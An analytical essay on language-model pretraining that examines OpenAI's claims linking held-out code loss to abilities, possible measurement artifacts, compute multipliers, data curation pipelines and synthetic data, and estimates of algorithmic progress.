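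Pachocki expects the contribution of automation to grow. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before one of them suddenly began to solve important ones. He thinks something similar could happen in deep learning research, and that a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. This seriously limits the analogy, because a model can check a proof by reasoning alone, but a new pretraining method has to be tried at scale, which takes chips and time.

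### Do abilities arrive at particular losses?

Pachocki's larger claim is that this one number largely describes what a model can do. He links particular values to particular abilities.

| Loss | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
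| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

In his account, pretraining creates latent abilities and post-training brings them out. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps in 2023. OpenAI noticed this and worked on it deliberately, which led to the reasoning models.

Mowshowitz accepts the facts but doubts they show that the lower loss caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, which came when the loss reached 0.76. Almost everything about AI models improves over time, so any two measures of them will tend to move together. He also asks how much of the gain in ability shows up in the loss.

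OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so it doesn't show how much pretraining contributed. Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. But reinforcement learning is especially effective in mathematics, so it could have produced much of that gain even on a weaker base model. The improvement was also uneven across tests. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

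The years when the loss stayed flat are evidence against a strong version of Pachocki's claim. OpenAI's finished models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the loss of the base models stayed about the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models around it, but Pachocki does not link any new ability to it in the essay. Raschka finds it fascinating how well the loss still correlates with perceived performance. The two do correlate across the whole period, but for most of 2023 to 2025 the loss would have been a poor guide to which OpenAI model was the most useful.

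Pachocki can answer that the abilities were there and OpenAI had not yet brought them out. He acknowledges that the measure misses advances outside pretraining. This defense is reasonable, and chain-of-thought reasoning is a good example of an ability that the right post-training brought out. But the defense also makes the claim hard to refute, because any ability that seems missing at a given loss might be present but undiscovered.

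OpenAI could get better evidence by giving the base models of GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 the same post-training, with the same tasks and amount of compute, and testing them on the same open problems. If only GPT-6.2 solved them, the case for pretraining would be strong, though a larger model might still differ from a smaller one in ways the loss does not measure. Pachocki's essay does not describe such a comparison.

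The claim is also weaker as a forecast than as a description, because the thresholds were identified after the fact. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point in response to the chart. Pachocki does make a prediction for the range of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't name an ability, so almost any impressive result would fit.

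A low loss doesn't guarantee correctness either, an objection that researchers at Google DeepMind have made, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Held-out code includes its programmers' mistakes and naming habits, and a model lowers its loss by predicting those too. Some of the improvement since GPT-4 may come from predicting details that have little to do with solving problems.

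A lower loss plausibly gives post-training more to work with. This more modest claim fits GPT-4, the reasoning models and the results of 2026, but it doesn't support treating 0.76 or 0.70 as a threshold at which a particular ability suddenly appears.

### Could the curve be an artifact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's suspicion, doubts it but thinks it is possible. He also mentions two weaknesses in the measurement, a possible change of tokenizer and the small amount of held-out text.

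GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k. GPT-4o and o4-mini use a newer one, o200k, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a document on the company's openly downloadable models. The vocabulary of o200k is about twice as large as that of cl100k. If OpenAI averaged each model's loss over that model's own tokens, the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are in different units.

A modest difference between tokenizers could hide most of the progress in the flat years. Suppose, hypothetically, that o200k, with its larger vocabulary, needs 3 percent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code than GPT-4's tokenizer does. A model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would then score 0.913 ÷ 0.97 = 0.941. A later model that scored 0.90 would appear to improve on GPT-4 by only 0.013, when the real improvement was 0.041.

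The same effect can't explain the steep fall if OpenAI used o200k throughout 2026, which it probably did. Suleyman says that Microsoft's model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, and an earlier Microsoft model has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, which is consistent with o200k. Failing to correct for the tokenizer change at GPT-4o would therefore make only the first half of the curve too flat.

Testing every model on the same files reduces the error from using a small sample. An unusually hard file raises all the losses, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between two models' losses. Suppose that the gap between two models varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average gap would be 0.5 ÷ √10,000 = 0.005 nats. The true error would be larger, because programmers reuse the same patterns and tokens in a codebase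 are therefore far from independent. It could easily reverse the order of two models with nearly equal losses, but it is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.15 nats between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2.

Adding more text of the same kind would not make the sample less narrow. One company's code, much of it presumably written to train and run AI models, may not represent code in general, and is even less likely to represent other writing. A developer that puts more code into its training data will lower its loss on such a test without necessarily improving the model elsewhere. If OpenAI began to count a code-heavy mid-training stage as part of the base model in 2026, the loss would drop abruptly then, and the drop would be weak evidence about the rest of pretraining.

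The age of the snapshot could also matter. If OpenAI took it after collecting GPT-4's training data, some of the code may use libraries missing from that data, which would give every later model an unfair advantage. But that advantage would grow gradually as newer libraries spread across the web, so it is a poor explanation for a curve that stays flat for three years and then drops.

Scoring the same models on other text would be the best check on Ord's suspicion. Pachocki says that evaluating older and modern models together on general text would be informative. If the 2026 models also predicted news, science and fiction much better than the older ones, measured in bits per byte to avoid most of the tokenizer problem, the steep fall in error would be hard to dismiss. Until someone publishes such results, the fall is good evidence that OpenAI's models got much better at predicting code like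 its own, but weaker evidence about pretraining as a whole.

### What the fall is worth in compute

The scaling law from the first section can convert the change in loss into effective compute. If GPT-4's method follows L(C) = E + A·C^(−α) on this text, the compute it needs to reach a loss L is

C = (A ÷ (L − E))^(1/α)

Dividing the compute for one loss by the compute for another removes the unknown constant A:

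C₂ ÷ C₁ = ((L₁ − E) ÷ (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

OpenAI's essay gives neither α nor the floor E for its code, so what follows is purely illustrative. With α = 0.1 and a floor of 0.5, GPT-4 is 0.413 above the floor and GPT-6.2 is 0.261 above it:

(0.413 ÷ 0.261)^10 ≈ 98

GPT-4's method would need about 98 times GPT-4's compute to match GPT-6.2. Taking GPT-4 as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 2 × 10²⁷. If the floor is 0.3 instead, the ratio of the distances shrinks and the multiplier drops to

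(0.613 ÷ 0.461)^10 ≈ 17

The next table adds a higher floor and the steeper curve that Gundlach and colleagues derived for web text. That curve's exponent of 6.5 corresponds to an α of about 0.154.

| Floor E | Multiplier at α = 0.10 | Multiplier at α = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 770 | 75 |

The same two losses are thus compatible with anything from a sixfold to a several-hundredfold increase. The record gives only an upper bound on the floor, which should be lower than the 0.732 a model has already reached. Pachocki says the floor is unknown but evidently expects losses of 0.68 to be attainable.

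Hardware estimates offer a rough check on the multipliers in the table. GPT-6 Astra probably used 30 to 130 times GPT-4's training compute, and GPT-6.2 is a later model in the same line. If OpenAI's methods have improved at all since 2022, effective compute should have grown faster than actual compute. A multiplier of 6 or 17 would mean that the methods had become less efficient, which is hard to believe. The lowest values in the table are therefore probably too low, and the floor is higher or the curve flatter than the calculation assumed. The check is rough because an unknown part of Astra's compute went into reinforcement learning, which does not lower the base model's loss, and because OpenAI may have overtrained the model.

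The multiplier also depends on the tokenizer. If GPT-4's loss in o200k tokens were really 0.941, as in the invented example, the multiplier with α = 0.1 and a floor of 0.5 would be about 190 instead of 98, so a 3 percent error in one loss would roughly double it.

An unknown floor can't explain the steep fall of 2026. As models approach the floor, each further reduction in loss takes more compute, so steady growth in effective compute would produce a curve that levels off, but OpenAI's curve turned downward. Pachocki concludes that, near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. The formula supports the claim that reducing loss takes more compute near the floor, but Pachocki's conclusion also assumes that intelligence grows in step with effective compute.

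The floor also determines how much effective compute it would take to reach Pachocki's next range, a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. With α = 0.1, it would take four to seven times GPT-6.2's effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and 14 to 41 times if the floor is 0.5.

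## How pretraining data changed

The text that models learn from also changed a great deal over the same years, which counts of training compute don't capture. OpenWebText, a widely used public data set from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, was starting with 252.6 billion web documents and keeping fewer than 4% of them.

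### From web crawl to training text

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents every step of Ai2's work on its open models of the same name. Like most public efforts, Ai2 began with Common Crawl, an archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. It used 104 snapshots, the last from December 2024. It also collected 238 million PDFs by running its own crawler on academic sites.

A crawled page contains menus, cookie notices and formatting code as well as the text someone wrote. Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page still includes much of this clutter. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained otherwise identical models on the plain-text version and on the output of two dedicated extraction programs. The model trained on the plain-text version scored 20.7 on their main benchmark average, and the other two scored 24.1 and 24.5.

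Ai2 then used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repeated lines, and pages not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents.

Many of those were copies. Ai2 computed a hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each document and deleted exact duplicates, which left 12.8 billion documents. To find near-duplicates, it used MinHash, which breaks each document into short overlapping pieces, hashes them and keeps the smallest values as a signature. Documents that share most of their pieces tend to have matching signatures, so a computer can find them without comparing every pair in full. Finally, Ai2 deleted long passages that recur across pages, such as footers. It finished with 9.7 billion documents.

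Removing more duplicates does not always help. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found that deduplicating across all 96 snapshots of their FineWeb data set at once barely improved the model. In one old snapshot, only a tenth of the text remained, and a model trained on it did worse than a model trained on the removed text. Pages that many sites copy, or that stay online for years, are apparently better on average than pages that appear once. They switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately, which kept 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and gave a better model.

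The remaining text still varies widely in quality, so developers train a classifier to score it. This is a small program that learns to tell good text from ordinary web text using examples of each. Many developers use fastText, a very fast classifier that looks mainly at words and short word sequences. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu et al., 2025) estimates that fastText can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors, while a classifier built on a language model would take about 6,000 hours of GPU time.

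Ai2 used its classifiers to sort the web text into 24 topics and 20 quality bands within each topic. To choose the proportions, it trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix. It then fitted a regression that predicted a model's bits per byte on each test task from its mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average. This mix had far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within a topic, Ai2 repeated the best text up to seven times and discarded the worst. The final mix had 5.9 trillion tokens, about 76 percent from web pages, 14 percent from PDFs and 7 percent from code repositories.

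The last decision is what order to train on the data in. The best text is scarce, so developers save much of it for mid-training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) is falling toward zero. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), Ai2 used 5 to 10 percent of training compute on this stage for its models before Olmo 3. The mid-training mix for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic: mathematics problems, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning.

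Ai2 kept question-and-answer data out of the main pretraining mix because there was too little of it to matter among trillions of tokens, and because it affects test scores so strongly that it would have obscured the effect of everything else. To test a candidate source for mid-training, Ai2 usually trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens from that source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. One set of rewritten mathematics pages raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 18.5 points over its score before the trial.

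### Public data sets since 2019

| Data set | Year | Tokens | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 2019 | about 9 billion | Reddit votes as a quality filter |
| C4 | 2020 | 160 billion | A Common Crawl snapshot cleaned by rules |
| The Pile | 2021 | about 300 billion | 22 varied sources |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 600 billion | Web text alone, with careful rules and deduplication |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion | 96 snapshots, with tests of each processing step |
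| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | 1.3 trillion | A classifier for educational value |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 3.8 trillion | A classifier that favors clear explanations |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 2025 | 1 trillion English, 120 billion Chinese | Trial training to choose the classifier's examples |

OpenWebText imitated WebText, the unreleased data set behind GPT-2. OpenAI built WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, so Reddit's users did the filtering. The text was fairly good, but there was very little of it.

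*The Pile* (2021) combined 22 sources into 825 gibibytes of text to increase variety, and Common Crawl supplied only 18 percent of the final mix by weight. A model saw some of the sources more than once in a single pass over the collection.

RefinedWeb went back to using only web data. In tests by Li and colleagues, it beat two collections that included sources such as Wikipedia, which suggested that good filtering could matter more than including prestigious sources. FineWeb then showed how much usable English text Common Crawl held. Penedo and colleagues made FineWeb-Edu by keeping only the pages that a classifier rated as highly educational, less than a tenth of FineWeb.

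Wang and colleagues tested candidate text before using it to train the classifier to recognize good text. They added the text to the last 10 billion training tokens of a nearly finished model with 1 billion parameters and measured how much the model improved. Each trial took about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a new model on 100 billion tokens. Text that passed the trial became the classifier's positive examples.

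The later data sets are smaller than FineWeb. They are mostly better selections from the same crawl, so they made each token more useful without adding to the supply.

### A controlled test

Li and colleagues built DataComp-LM (DCLM) to compare pretraining data sets while holding the model, training settings and compute fixed, since a change in any of these could also explain a better score. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from all of Common Crawl before 2023 and defined five test sizes, from 412 million parameters and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to 6.9 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. At each size, all participants use the same training code and number of training tokens.

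The main score averages 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. Each model in the table has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens, using 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| Classifier taught with Wikipedia, best 10% | 35.7 |
| Classifier taught with a mix like GPT-3's, best 10% | 37.5 |
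| Classifier taught with instructions and explanations, best 10% | 41.0 |
| The same classifier, best 20% | 38.7 |

The best classifier was trained on instructions paired with answers and on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. It beat RefinedWeb by 4.1 points with no extra training compute. The choice of examples mattered a lot, since the classifier trained on Wikipedia did worse than RefinedWeb's rules alone.

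A model trained on the finished data set, DCLM-Baseline, scored 44.1 after 138 billion tokens, while one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 after twice as many. On this measure, training on DCLM-Baseline took less than half the compute to match FineWeb-Edu, which was also carefully filtered.

Li and colleagues also trained a model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on the 22 tasks with 6.6 times less compute. This comparison is less informative about data, because the two models also differ in design and training. Li and colleagues had also added mathematics and code to the training data.

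The researchers checked whether the gains came from questions in the MMLU knowledge test leaking into the training text. Removing the matches they could find changed the score from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions probably don't explain the gains. They could not study how much scores vary between repeated runs. A difference of 4 points is probably real, but some of the smaller differences in the table may not be.

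### Quality in a scaling law

The scaling law L(N, D) counts every token as equal. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a number Q for data quality, which is 1 for clean, representative text and falls toward 0 as the text gets worse:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ)

The simplest way to set Q is to subtract the share of corrupted tokens from 1. If a tenth of the tokens are corrupted, Q is 0.9. The constant γ sets how much a drop in quality hurts.

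In this formula, lower quality has the same effect as less data. D tokens of quality Q give the same loss as D · Q^(γ/β) clean tokens, the effective amount of data. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, halving the effective data would raise Chinchilla's penalty for finite data from 0.16 to 0.20. A larger model could make up for this increase but would need more compute.

Subramanyam and colleagues tested the formula on translation and ordinary web text, with three amounts of data and seven levels of added noise. Loss rose predictably as data quality, Q, fell, but effective data shrank proportionally less than Q. Corrupting a fifth of the tokens raised the loss less than removing a fifth of the data would have.

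Random noise is much easier to measure than the difference between a good explanation and a dull advertisement. There is no agreed way to assign Q to a web page, so in practice developers still find out how useful text is by training on it.

A single value of Q also can't suit models of every size. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added web pages with their words in random order to a small training set. This made a model with 15 million parameters worse, but a model with 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did better with most amounts of scrambled text than with none. Their explanation is that a scrambled page still shows which words belong together, and a larger model can learn this without confusing scrambled text with normal text.

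### Too little good text

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for all the text on the internet. Good text is far scarcer. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, and only about 1 trillion without near-duplicates. Microsoft AI's 30 trillion pretraining tokens would take about eight passes over DCLM-Baseline, and the 144 trillion in the compute-optimal estimate for Claude Mythos would take about 38.

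A developer without enough good text can repeat what it has. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost by training models for 1 to 16 epochs, or passes over the same text. For each run they found how much fresh text would have given the same loss in a single pass. The value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U) ÷ (D − U)

where U is the number of unique tokens, D the total number the model trained on, and U_eq the equivalent amount of fresh text. Suppose a model trains four times on 1 billion tokens and ends up as good as a model trained once on 3.4 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens did the work of 2.4 billion fresh ones, so η is 0.8.

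In their main experiments, a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text, or almost no loss. Repeated tokens fell to an average value of one half after R_c epochs:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives about five epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The popular rule that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh data is therefore reasonable for compute-optimal models and somewhat strict for overtrained ones.

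Repeating data hurts larger models more when the amount of unique text is fixed. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model, and further passes made the models worse. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that earlier scaling laws can't describe this harm because they assume the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially and their total benefit approaches a ceiling, so extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check had a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

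The timing of repeats also matters. Repeating the same portion of text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats across training, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. All these models were very small by current standards, so the exact numbers of epochs may not hold for a frontier model.

The alternative to repeating data is to filter it less strictly. Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered Common Crawl with five filtered versions, starting from a pool of 670 million tokens. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool if they trained long enough. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat about 700 times.

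They then varied the size of the pool and estimated that the full 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb's filters at about 10³⁰ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra probably used a few hundred to well over a thousand times less compute, so the result doesn't mean that today's developers should stop filtering. The estimate also extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger, so a small error in the trend would change it greatly.

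It is more certain that the best filter gets looser as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that never repeated text. Keeping the top 3 percent of the data worked best at small compute budgets, but looser filters overtook it as compute increased. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with FineWeb-Edu, which beat the full FineWeb on one test after 8 billion tokens but lost to it on several tests after 380 billion.

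Overtraining makes it harder to choose how strictly to filter. An overtrained model needs a huge number of tokens, which favors a loose filter. But it is also small for its compute budget, and small models get less out of poor text. In the same 2025 experiments, the shift toward lighter filtering was much more gradual when the model stayed the same size and only the number of tokens grew. For Olmo 3, Ai2 compromised by repeating the best pages several times, using ordinary ones once and leaving out the worst. In its tests, this worked better than taking one copy of everything above a quality cutoff.

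### Rephrased and synthetic text

Developers can also make new text with a language model. In rephrasing, the model rewrites an existing page, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. For fully synthetic text, developers give the model little more than a topic, and it generates the content. Rephrasing is less likely to introduce factual errors because the model works from a source.

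Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different blends of web and synthetic text. At the larger data budgets, a blend of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no faster than web text. Synthetic textbooks on their own were clearly worse, but a blend with one third textbooks did better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

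The speedup is large, but the web text in this comparison was unfiltered Common Crawl. Rephrasing text into clear prose improves it in some of the same ways as filtering, so the speedup over a filtered data set like DCLM-Baseline would probably be smaller.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline. The team rewrote FineWeb pages in several formats and trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Training on DCLM's data gave an average score of 13.8 over 12 benchmarks, and training on the original versions of the high-quality FineWeb pages used for the rewrites gave 11.8.

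| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Adding web text helped in every format, though hardly at all for mathematics problems. The models improved greatly at answering questions about a passage but fell behind on everyday common sense. Some of the improvement may come from the rewritten text resembling the tests.

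The format mattered much more than the size of the model doing the rewriting. Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters produced better training text than the one with 27 billion. Variety seems to matter too. A Qwen 3 model followed the instructions for mathematics problems perfectly, but it opened 115 of 1,000 documents with the same text. SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, gave complete solutions only 68 percent of the time, yet models trained on its more varied output performed better. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to make FinePhrase, an open data set of 486 billion tokens.

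Kang and colleagues found that about 30 percent rephrased text was best, but Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60 to 80 percent. The results probably differ because Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, which favors models trained on ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of them in question form.

They do agree that simply restating a page is not enough. Ai2 reached a similar conclusion when it tested parts of Nvidia's synthetic data set for use in Olmo 3. It kept the varied questions and answers but rejected the summaries, knowledge lists and other rewrites, which did worse than natural text.

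A common worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models lose variety and get worse. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rephrased text, but they saw some of the predicted pattern in blends with synthetic textbooks. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, and the risk could be greater over many rounds, especially as AI-written pages fill the web that developers crawl.

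### What closed laboratories do

OpenAI used to publish details of its pretraining data. For GPT-3, in 2020, it reported filtering Common Crawl with a classifier trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books, and removing near-duplicates with MinHash. OpenAI was therefore using several steps of the modern pipeline before public data sets widely adopted them. Penedo and colleagues write that data curation is now often a closely guarded trade secret, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own web crawls.

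There is some direct evidence that developers use synthetic text. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), the developers of Kimi, Qwen and Grok have put substantial compute into rephrasing, and OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in developing GPT-5. Neither statement includes the proportion of synthetic text in the pretraining mix or a measure of how much it helped.

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay by a researcher at Hugging Face, describes laboratories training large models that they never release and using them to write training text for smaller ones. This would make economic sense, since large models are expensive to serve, but the essay offers no documents to support the claim. The finding that a 1-billion-parameter model can rephrase text as well as a much larger one is a reason to doubt that writing pretraining text requires a large model. Writing hard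 reasoning problems for later training stages may still require one.

If Anthropic really trained Mythos on about 144 trillion tokens, it used almost ten times as much text as FineWeb contains. It would probably have needed some combination of looser filters, repeated text, synthetic text and sources outside the public crawl, but outsiders can't tell how much of each.

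## How much of the improvement came from data

Developers usually improve their data and their model recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The best-known historical estimate measures how much compute all the pretraining improvements combined have saved.

### A halving every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They started from the scaling law L(N, D) and assumed that parameters and tokens become more productive every year:

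L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are yearly growth rates estimated from the data. A newer model then has the same loss as an older one that has more parameters and was trained on more text. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

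Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. In the conference version of their paper, the central estimate is still 8 months, but the 90 percent interval is about 2 to 22 months.

Extending the trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of about 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues quote this figure for 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole data set. Small changes in the halving time make a huge difference over nine years:

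| Halving time | Total saving over nine years |
|---|---|
| 14.3 months (upper end of the 95% interval) | about 190× |
| 8.4 months (preferred fit) | about 7,400× |
| 7.5 months (median across fits, conference version) | about 22,000× |
| 4.5 months (lower end of the 95% interval) | about 17 million× |

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, and they did not directly observe a saving of even 10,000-fold. They also can't distinguish better data from better use of data, since either would make each token more productive. In most of their comparisons, the efficiency gain came almost entirely from the data term. This fits the idea that data improved a lot, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

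*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic problem with the fit, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. If laboratories with weak methods compensate by training on more text, the fit will understate how useful more text is and overstate how much methods improved over time. If the laboratories with the most text also have the best methods, it will overstate the value of text and understate the improvement in methods.

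Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that their rate of progress could therefore be nine times too high, which would turn a halving time of 8 months into one of 6 years. But much of the difference in β probably arises because Ho and colleagues left the irreducible loss out of their preferred fit, so their exponent describes the whole loss, including the part that no amount of text can remove. For Gopher, the penalty for finite data is 0.25, about an eighth of the predicted loss of 1.99, so an exponent of 0.37 on that penalty corresponds to about 0.05 on the whole loss. Leaving out the irreducible loss shrinks the estimated effect of time in the same proportion as β, so the rate of progress, which is the ratio of the effect of time to β, need not change.

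Whitfill's general objection still holds, because developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute and the method themselves.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind almost all language models since about 2018. Their model had 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one component with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

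| Improvement | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the original method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

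The combined improvement was smaller than the separate gains suggested. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four older components. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. Developers tune the parts of a modern model to work together, so swapping one out can reduce efficiency by more than that part originally added.

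They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured overall gain was 7.9. Multiplying 7.9 by rough figures from other papers for improvements they did not test (2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenizers) gives about 76. Ho and colleagues' figure is 290 times as large.

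### Gains that grow with scale

Tests on tiny models can miss most of an innovation's value if its benefit grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues call such innovations scale-dependent. A scale-independent innovation has the same compute multiplier at every budget.

To look for scale-dependent gains, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted L − E = A·C^(−α) to each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Solving both formulas for the compute that gives the same loss shows how far the LSTM falls behind:

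C_LSTM ÷ C_Transformer ∝ C_Transformer^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C_Transformer^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. At the compute developers typically used in 2017, the extrapolated advantage is about 77 times.

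Gundlach and colleagues found one other large gain that depends on scale. It came from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to how developers split compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Their recommendation works about as well as Hoffmann's at moderate budgets, but it wastes more and more compute as budgets grow.

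The next table gives their reconstruction of the savings at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which was typical of notable models in 2023 but less than a thousandth of what GPT-4 used.

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 |
| Scale-independent improvements, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

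On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total. The improvements to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed its scaling exponent, which was 0.089 for the retro version and 0.093 for the modern one.

The historical estimate can therefore count the effect of larger training runs as algorithmic progress. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs. Ho and colleagues' method would still show rapid algorithmic progress every year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would keep growing. The estimate also depends on the choice of reference model. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63 percent a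 year relative to the LSTM, but does not improve relative to an ordinary Transformer, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

However, the advantage of mixture-of-experts may grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which it does. One estimates the advantage at 7 times for 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20 times for 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought also used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study to calculate what progress would have been without larger compute budgets. By its calculation, efficiency improved from 2017 to 2025 by a factor of about 21,400 for a developer whose compute grew with the field, but only 155 for one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that 155 came from the Transformer.

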